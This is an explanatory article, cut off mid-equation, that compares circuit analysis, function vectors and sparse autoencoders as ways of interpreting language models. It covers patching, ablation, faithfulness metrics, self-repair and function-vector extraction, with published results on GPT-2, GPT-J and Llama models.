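# Sparse Autoencoders and Function Vectors Compared with Circuit Analysis in Language Models

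## Components, directions and interventions in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most of the work concerns language models, which take in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can inspect every number inside an open model, but the numbers are unlabelled, so researchers must first choose a unit of explanation. The unit can be a component, which is a part that the designers built in, such as an attention head. Circuit analysis uses a larger unit, a subgraph of components and their connections that together produce a behaviour. Function vectors and sparse autoencoders use directions in the model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text. A function vector is a single direction that triggers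 a task, and a sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

Circuit analysis and function vectors differ mainly in whether they explain a model's behavior by a set of connected parts or by a direction that many parts may write and read. The best-known cases do not fit the contrast people sometimes draw between local circuits and distributed vectors, since a circuit can easily have more parts than a function vector. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, predicts the name "Mary" after the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, about 18%. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built their vectors from 10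 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, which is about 2%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, and because Todd and colleagues chose the number ten, keeping the heads with the strongest effects.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Through the stack runs the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every component adds its output. This way of describing the architecture goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For a single token position, Todd and colleagues write it as

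hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, mₗ is the output of that layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and aₗⱼ is the output of its j-th attention head. If one follows the formula back to the first layer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream at any depth equals the vector for the input token plus everything that heads and MLP layers have added so far.

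Attention mixes information across tokens, while an MLP layer transforms the vector at each token separately (Ladner and Althoff, 2026, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*). An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values, projects the result back to the width of the residual stream and adds it to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, usually into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate and uses a second matrix to return the result to the stream's width. Barez and colleagues write that MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

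After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can work out how much each component added to a given logit. The model rescales the stream before components read it, but for a fixed input this mostly multiplies every contribution by the same factor. The components are not independent, because what a head in layer 8 adds depends on what the earlier layers added.

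If five heads in three different layers write along the same direction, a later component reads only the sum of their contributions. This is the main reason for studying directions in their own right, and it is also why finding a direction does not show which components produced it.

### In-context learning

Many of the experiments use prompts of the form "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". A capable model continues with "slow", although the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites and the model's weights have not changed. This ability to perform a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Todd and colleagues assembled more than 40 such tasks, most of them simple mappings from one word to another, such as a country to its capital, an English word to its French translation, or a verb to its past tense.

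The format suits experiments because a researcher can shuffle the answers. "Hot → small, big → cold, fast →" keeps the same words and layout but breaks the relation between each word and its answer. On six tasks, GPT-J still answered 39.1% of queries correctly with shuffled examples, against 5.5% with no examples. The answers evidently still provide some information about the task, since a list of French words suggests that the next answer should be French, however the words are paired.

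### Patching, ablation and steering

Researchers test whether a model uses an activation by changing it and observing the output. Activation patching takes the new value from another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with its saved value, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information that differs between the prompts. Repeating this for every layer shows where that difference affects the output.

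The choice of prompts determines what such a map can show. Both prompts are in English and state a location, so the experiment cannot detect the parts that handle English or locations in general. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead identify the parts that handle the language. The results also depend on the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris", because contributions to the stream add up in logits. The same increase of 2 in a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or forty, depending on the starting probability.

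Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest version sets it to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and pointed out that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on the usual average as a kind of constant. They used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. If a head always outputs some name, the average keeps the information that there is a name but removes which name it is. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an objection to both versions, that zeros and averages take the model too far from any state it could reach. Patching reduces this problem because the new value comes from a real run.

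Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream during generation, changing h to h + αv, where α sets the vector's strength. The vector is often the average activation on texts that show a behaviour minus the average on texts that do not. Adding a function vector while the model processes a prompt without examples is the same operation, but the vector is computed differently. Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering is evidence of causal influence but does not establish a mechanism, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

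In the table below, the clean prompt is the one that produces the behaviour and the corrupted prompt is the altered one.

| Operation | Value at the chosen place | What a large effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The model needed the component's output, or could not cope with zeros |
| Mean ablation | Average over a reference set | The model needed the part that varies with the input |
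| Patching corrupted into clean ("noising") | Value from the corrupted run | The activation was necessary for the behaviour |
| Patching clean into corrupted ("denoising") | Value from the clean run | The activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour |
| Steering | Existing value plus a vector | The vector is able to change the behaviour |

### Necessary and sufficient parts

The two directions of patching can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer activates when both words are present there, and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of two random words.

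Patching corrupted values into the clean run shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary, because corrupting either one breaks the completion. In the reverse experiment, which patches clean values into the corrupted run, restoring the head has no effect because the second position still holds a random word instead of "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already includes the head's contribution. The neuron is therefore sufficient, and a researcher who ran only this second experiment would miss the head. Similarly, when injecting a vector restores a task, the experiment shows that the vector is enough for the later layers, but not how the model produced it.

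When either of two components can do a task alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so ablating one may have little effect. Wang and colleagues found examples of this in heads that take over copying the name only after the usual heads are ablated. The replacement tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, which would make the original component look less than a third as important as it is.

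Automatic searches have these blind spots too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that restores one component at a time and discards any that makes no difference. If a behaviour needs two components jointly, restoring the first changes nothing, so the search drops it from the circuit. Restoring the second then brings the behaviour back, so the search reports only the second. To evaluate a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains, a score called faithfulness.

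### Superposition and components with several uses

Even a well-run ablation can be hard to interpret, because one component may serve several purposes. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A feature here is any property with its own direction, and sparse autoencoders try to recover these directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that an n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. When one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it seem slightly active too, which is called interference. If each feature occurs rarely, interference is also rare, and the benefit of the extra capacity can outweigh it.

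*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) illustrates superposition with six features in three dimensions. The model can represent only three of the features without superposition, but all six if they overlap. The paper also quotes a lower bound on the largest overlap (the absolute dot product) among ν unit vectors in m dimensions, √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))). This bound is 0.45, a severe overlap, for six vectors in three dimensions, but about 0.036 for 50,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open models. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis, partly because neurons that respond to unrelated concepts can arise without it.

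Attention heads also mix purposes. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most associated with each head in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. Because this evidence is indirect, the study also checked one head in layer 10 without sparse autoencoders. On each of two separate tasks, ablating this head hurt performance more than ablating any other head in the layer. A researcher who tested only one of those tasks could conclude that the head takes part in it, but would not learn what else the ablation damaged.

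Conversely, several heads can share one job. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model into simple pieces that can span several heads. One head put most of its attention on the preceding token, and an ordinary analysis would have labelled it the previous-token head. But when they removed the interaction between a single pair of pieces, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head of the layer that had attended strongly to them. The model has only 67 million parameters, so it is uncertain how common this is in large models.

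### Four senses of "distributed"

The word "distributed" is confusing because writers use it in several senses. Anthropic has pointed out that "distributed representations" already combines two ideas, composition (describing something by several independent features at once) and superposition. Comparing circuits with vectors requires distinguishing four other senses. A task can be distributed over heads, when several of them contribute to it; over token positions, when part of the information is at the examples in the prompt and part at the final arrow; over layers, when components at several depths contribute to it; or over features, when only a combination of directions represents the task.

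A computation can be distributed over heads, layers, token positions or features, and a result about one of these is little evidence about the others. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small includes 18% of the model's heads but only 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a token position, because each head matters only at particular places in the sentence. A function vector combines the outputs of heads in several layers, all taken at the last token of the prompt, into a single vector, so it is distributed over heads and layers but not over positions. This does not determine how many features a sparse autoencoder would need to express that vector.

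### What counts as a reasoning task

"Reasoning" covers a wide range of tasks in this literature. The simplest are one-step word relations, such as opposites and capitals. The sentences about Mary and John require the model to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, combines that task with addition and subtraction of numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions. Multi-hop questions require the model to chain facts, as in "Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?" Long written reasoning is at the far end of the range, and a model may produce thousands of tokens of working before it answers.

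Findings from one kind of analysis may not hold for another, or even for another model. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the benchmark's Mary-and-John sentences right but only 6% of the multiple-choice questions and none of the additions, so it has no working mechanism for addition to find. Meta's much larger Llama-3.1 8B scores 71%, 92% and 96% on the same three tasks. The prompts also differ. Mueller and colleagues give no examples in theirs because they consider in-context learning hard to separate from the task itself, whereas function vectors come from prompts full of examples. A circuit for addition may therefore describe how a model adds, while a function vector for addition may describe how the model identifies addition as the task.

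These tools are hardest to apply to long written reasoning. Most circuit-discovery methods explain the choice of a single token, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as an open difficulty. Each token the model generates also becomes part of its input, so the text can store an intermediate result for later use, and no single activation has to hold it.

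## Tracing a task to a circuit of attention heads and layers

Circuit analysis starts from a behaviour and works back to the components that produce it. The best-studied case is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing name is the indirect object of the second clause. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

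Wang and colleagues sort the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven classes and argue that the heads discard the repeated name and output the remaining one.

| Head class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
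| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | The final "to" | Pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
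| Backup name mover heads | The final "to" | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

### Path patching and the backup heads

Ordinary activation patching is not precise enough to trace a chain of heads. Replacing a head's output changes the input of every later component, so the experiment cannot distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that helps another head write it. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes only the head's contribution to a chosen receiver. The replacement value comes from running the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no answer is correct.

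The researchers began with the logits as the receiver. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name on average, and a separate test of their weights showed that they copy names in general. The researchers then used the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where those heads attend, as the receivers. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 affected these queries, and patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention back towards "John". Tracing back one more step led the researchers to the heads that detect the repetition.

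These heads mostly pass along a position rather than a name. Patching in a signal for a different position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in a different repeated name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once to check for duplicates they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They labelled the eight strongest of these heads backup name movers, although only four closely resembled the originals. They suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favours models that can work without any one part.

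The account also omits the MLP layers. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes how attention moves information in these sentences without explaining what the MLP layers contribute.

### Measuring faithfulness

Let m be a measure of performance such as the logit difference. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ for the model with everything ablated. The usual definition of faithfulness is then

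faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 2.6. The circuit's faithfulness is (2.6 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.1 / 3.5 = 0.6, so it recovers 60% of the performance that ablation removes. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit outperforms the full model and is negative if it does worse than the empty circuit. Wang and colleagues used a ratio without the baseline, which would give 0.65 in this example. Their own circuit scored 87%.

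A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still miss half of the mechanism. If a model runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and either is enough for the task, one alone is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and checked that the two still performed alike. Their circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but failed when they searched step by step for the most damaging sets. For some of those sets, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

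They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it scored better on faithfulness. But removing heads at random easily showed that it was incomplete, which made it the worse explanation.

### Automatic discovery

Tracing a circuit by hand is laborious, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates the slowest step. A researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts, the measure and the units. The algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), then treats the model as a graph whose edges connect its components. Working from the output back to the input, it replaces the value on one edge at a time with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this increases the distance between the output distribution and the full model's by less than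 a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. A higher threshold produces a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC, an algorithm for finding circuits, used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 edges, all of which an earlier manual study had found. But the algorithm was very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts and failed at some settings.

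ACDC is also slow, because every edge it tests requires another run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If e is the value on an edge and L the performance measure, the predicted change in L from corrupting the edge is

(e_corrupted − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e

with the gradient taken at the clean value. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and it treats the effect as a straight line. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, obtained scores for every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, and kept the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

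Attribution patching approximates the true patching effects poorly. On a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. It still matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, perhaps because finding a circuit only requires ranking important edges above unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues recommend running attribution patching first and then applying ACDC to the remaining edges. They also warn that the published circuits used to judge the methods are themselves imperfect.

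### Circuits in written deductions

Most of this work concerns a single predicted word. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) applied patching to reasoning that a model writes out. Their problems list some facts, represented by letters, and rules for deriving new ones. At each step the model picks a fact, decides whether to add another, names a rule and writes down the conclusion. In a preliminary test, models were least certain at tokens that select a fact, stop the selection or choose a rule, so the study concentrated on these decisions.

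For each decision, the researchers built pairs of prompts that differ in one fact or rule, so that a different token becomes correct. They patched heads at the position just before the decision, and separately at the place in the prompt where the fact or rule had changed. Across five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, patching the 30 best heads at the decision position restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing facts and rules, and 60–85% for stopping. In Llama-3.1 8B, 30 heads are about 3% of the total of 1,024. The heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers, and patching 30 of them usually restored much less. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many heads with overlapping information do the reading, while each decision depends on few heads.

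They then ablated about 3% of the heads, covering all three decisions, while the models wrote out their deductions. The share of correct steps fell from about 65% for Qwen3-8B and 50% for Llama-3.1 8B to nearly zero. Ablating random heads in the same layers did much less damage. Microsoft's phi-4 fell to 35% and 41% on two established logic benchmarks, close to chance, but still produced deductions in the right format. General-knowledge scores also fell noticeably, but by less.

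These ablations set the heads' outputs to zero, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that part of the damage may come from the unnatural zeros rather than the loss of a reasoning mechanism. The random control only partly rules this out, since zeroing a head with a large, steady output probably disturbs later layers more than zeroing a head with a small one. The patching results avoid this problem, but the researchers held the preceding text fixed during patching, so each result explains only one decision.

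### Competing heads in long problems

In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why models fail when a familiar kind of problem needs more steps than usual. They used seven tasks, including multiplication, short coding problems and a parity puzzle written in words, with 10 to 50 actions to track. Most mistakes fell into a few types. For example, 78.6% of the errors in the parity puzzle with 50 actions came from recalling the wrong name. The researchers could therefore compare right and wrong predictions at particular tokens.

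In Qwen2.5-7B, the later-layer heads that write the answer were largely the same for right and wrong answers, with six of the top ten in common. These heads carried evidence for the right and the wrong token at once. In earlier layers, the heads supporting right answers were almost entirely different from those supporting wrong answers, apart from a few that every prediction needed. Zeroing a single early head that supported wrong answers could raise the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. The heads that supported the corrected answers overlapped by 93% with those that supported answers that were right from the start.

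Li and colleagues turned this into a correction method. When the model is uncertain about a token, a small classifier picks heads to switch off. Average accuracy on the seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 48.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and to 61.3% when the method was given the exact locations of the errors. The stronger Qwen3-8B gained less, from 80.5% to 82.1%. These interventions also set head outputs to zero, but general damage is unlikely to explain a gain in accuracy. The results suggest that a model can contain competing routes for the same task, and the route a circuit search finds may depend on whether the model answers the prompts correctly.

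### Reuse of an arithmetic circuit

If a circuit captures an ability, knowing when a model uses that circuit should help predict where the ability carries over. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, 2026) tested this on 13 models, using 2,000 sums such as "44 + 22 =" written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

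For each format, they used attribution patching to find the 1% of MLP units (individual coordinates inside the MLP layers) that most affected the model's answer. They used the answer the model actually gave, not the correct one, because a model that fails may not be using the mechanism that produces correct answers. The overlap with the circuit for digits, measured as shared units divided by all units in either set, averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. At an overlap of 0.145, about a quarter of the units in each set are also in the other, compared with about 1% for random sets.

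Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58), but the trend in Italian was not statistically significant. The circuit also helped predict which individual sums a model would get right. Accuracy was close to zero when the units of the digit circuit contributed little, while success was more likely but still uncertain when they contributed a lot, so their contribution predicts failure more reliably than success. In Llama-3.1 8B, this measure did at least as well as classifiers trained on the model's activations. Uncertainty in the model's next-token prediction was a slightly better predictor in English and a much better one in the other two languages.

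"Circuit" has a looser meaning here than in the work on GPT-2, because De Varda and colleagues identify a set of units without tracing the connections between them. They also say they cannot infer what the units compute. Their study covers only MLP units, while Nguyen and colleagues looked only at attention heads, so the two results do not show whether arithmetic and deduction differ in how widely they are distributed.

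### What the ablation contributes to the result

The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit depends on how the researchers ablated the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the measurement with other reasonable choices. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Using values from a corrupted prompt instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, with particular edges at particular positions, had a median well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so even when the average was respectable, the circuit did much better or worse than the model in many cases.

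Miller and colleagues traced part of the problem to the definition of the task, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Patching that edge with values from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the edge appears irrelevant, but setting it to zero removes the position information and breaks the program. Both results are correct, because patching preserves the position information even when the circuit leaves out the edge, while zero ablation preserves it only if the circuit includes the edge. The original evaluation of ACDC searched for a circuit using patched values but compared the result with the circuit defined by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared it with the circuit defined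 by patching instead, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and patching from other prompts gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons in ordinary language models.

The ablation used to isolate a circuit can itself supply the correct answer. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a clause such as "Mary was happy" to the indirect-object sentences, so that both names occur twice. An algorithm that discards every repeated name would then have no name left to output. GPT-2 small still chose correctly about 89% of the time, though its logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12. The circuit alone had a logit difference of 2.72, a faithfulness of 1.29 relative to the full model. With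 a third "Mary", the faithfulness was 2.59.

The circuit outperformed the model because the ablation had removed every route into the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the second "John". Those heads could no longer detect that "Mary" was repeated too, so they always steered the prediction away from the wrong name. Testing the circuit only on the original sentences would not have revealed this, because they repeat only "John".

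### Self-repair

The backup heads are one case of a general pattern called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared how much a head directly adds to the logit of the correct next token with how much that logit falls when they ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair.

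Some of the compensation comes from rescaling the residual stream before the output. Removing a head usually shortens the stream's vector, so the model divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect. Some also comes from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. Neither mechanism requires a dedicated backup component.

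Self-repair also varies greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and it occasionally overcompensates, so that the model does better without the head. Researchers therefore cannot correct ablation results by a fixed factor such as 70%.

### Is there one circuit for a task?

Circuit searches usually average over a set of prompts and return a single circuit, which assumes that the model processes all the prompts the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption by mixing addition prompts with prompts that asked which object a sentence had placed in which box. In Llama-3.1 8B, each task's circuit was useless for the other task, but a circuit found on an equal mixture worked for both. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

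| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was essentially the two separate circuits combined. Of its edges, 28% were in both circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A circuit can therefore have a high faithfulness score without being a single mechanism.

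The same may happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject of four tasks and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The 7 pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because a one-way result could also mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more.

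Several good circuits may exist even for a fixed set of prompts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate circuit and found multiple circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subgraphs that each solve the indirect-object task perfectly but overlap by only 4.1%. The choice of unit also matters. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits of whole components stay consistent across examples of a task, but unrelated tasks have similar circuits because they share most of their MLP layers. It also finds that circuits of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between its examples.

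"The" circuit for a task is therefore shorthand for a circuit that depends on the choice of prompts, units, ablation method and size limit. This weakens the claim that a particular set of heads is the model's only way of doing the task. The causal findings still hold, because the name movers in GPT-2 small do copy names, even if other subgraphs could also pass the test.

Miller and colleagues recommend deciding what a circuit should explain before choosing an ablation method. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who wants only the choice between names. They add that a circuit specified by edges and positions should be tested on those same edges and positions.

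Others reply that circuits can differ more in structure than in computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that discovery methods find structurally different circuits that implement the same computation. Nainani and colleagues offer some support for this, since their search for new circuits on their altered sentences found every head of the original circuit again, with 92% and 85% of the edges in common. The only additions were connections from the extra words. Ambiguity may also depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

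Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which first groups the prompts by which edges matter for each one and then searches for a circuit in each group. On mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed in both directions, the resulting circuits split clearly between the variants in four pairs, compared with two pairs under random grouping. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms that still need testing.

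## Extracting a task as a function vector and injecting it elsewhere

To find a function vector, Todd and colleagues first patch one attention head at a time, as many circuit searches do. They search only attention heads because these are the components that can carry information from the examples to the last token of the prompt. They then sum what the important heads write to the residual stream at that token, without tracing how the heads connect.

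### From head outputs to a vector

For a task such as giving opposites, the method has five steps.

1. Run the model on 100 prompts that each contain ten correct examples and a new query. Record every head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts. Write ā for this average.
2. Build 25 prompts with shuffled answers.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output at the last token with ā, and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer. This change is the head's causal indirect effect.
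4. Average the effect over the shuffled prompts and over many tasks (18 for GPT-J).
5. Keep the heads with the highest averages. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' ā values on that task.

In symbols, where p̃ is a shuffled prompt, y the correct answer and A the chosen set of heads:

effect of a head = P(y | p̃, head output replaced by ā) − P(y | p̃)

v = Σ ā, summed over the heads in A

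Suppose patching one head raises a model's probability for the correct opposite from 0.08 to 0.14 on a shuffled prompt. The head's effect on that task is 0.06. If its effect is 0.03 on capitals and zero on past tenses, its average over the three tasks is 0.03. The highest average measured for any head was about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, a much larger model from Meta, so no single head comes close to restoring a task.

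Because step 4 averages over tasks, the function vectors for opposites and for capitals come from the same heads and differ only in what those heads output. A head that matters for just one task may not be selected. In GPT-J, the gain for most tasks levelled off at around ten of the 448 heads, or about 2%, although some tasks benefited from more. Todd and colleagues increased the number roughly in proportion for larger models, using 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B.

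The researchers add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B). The chosen heads are in several layers, so adding their sum at one layer adds some outputs earlier or later than usual. This seems to matter little, since adding each head's average output at its own layer worked about as well. A raw average also includes whatever a head outputs regardless of the task, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) explores building the vectors from task-specific deviations instead.

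### Accuracy on prompts without examples

The main test used six tasks: opposites, capitalisation, country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. GPT-NeoX, in the table below, is an open model with 20 billion parameters.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
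| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These scores cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so GPT-J's 57.5% is the share of its few-shot ability that the vector restores, not its accuracy on all queries. When Todd and colleagues included the other queries, GPT-J's results were similar, with slight drops on a few tasks.

Choosing particular heads made a large difference. A baseline that instead added the whole residual stream at the last token, averaged over the good prompts, reached only 9.5% in GPT-J without examples, compared with 57.5% for the function vector. With shuffled examples the gap was smaller, 79.5% against 90.8%. The whole stream contains more than the task, including information about the particular queries and the layout, and some of this probably interferes.

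Accuracy on individual tasks varied widely. In a separate GPT-J experiment on the same six tasks, it ranged from 19.7% for past tenses to 83.2% for capitals. On 34 further tasks, average accuracy was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on finding synonyms, matching athletes to their sports, changing a first letter to lower case or judging whether a film review was positive.

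The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences that didn't resemble a list of examples. The researchers added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated, then checked whether the answer appeared in the first five generated tokens. After "The word "x", means", the share of completions with the opposite of x rose from 1.5% to 55.2%. Four other wordings gave between 46.0% and 67.7%. Results for the past-tense task varied more, from 16.1% to 67.2% depending on the sentence. With the vector for translating into French, GPT-J defined "daily" as "tous les jours", and it sometimes kept writing in French after translating the word, so the vector evidently carries more than a mapping between single words. Changing the layout of the prompt lowered accuracy and made it less predictable, which raises the question of whether the same heads carry a task in every format.

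### What the later layers contribute

Later layers must process the vector before it can affect the answer, because its effect falls to nearly zero when it is injected in the last third or so of the layers. In Llama 2 70B, the sharp drop comes after layer 48 of 80. If the vector produced these results simply by making a set of likely answers more probable, such as capital cities for questions about capitals, it should work at least as well near the output, where little computation remains.

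Opposites provide a separate argument. Suppose that the vector v worked by shifting a word's own vector w to its opposite w′. Opposites go both ways, so the same shift would have to satisfy

w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w

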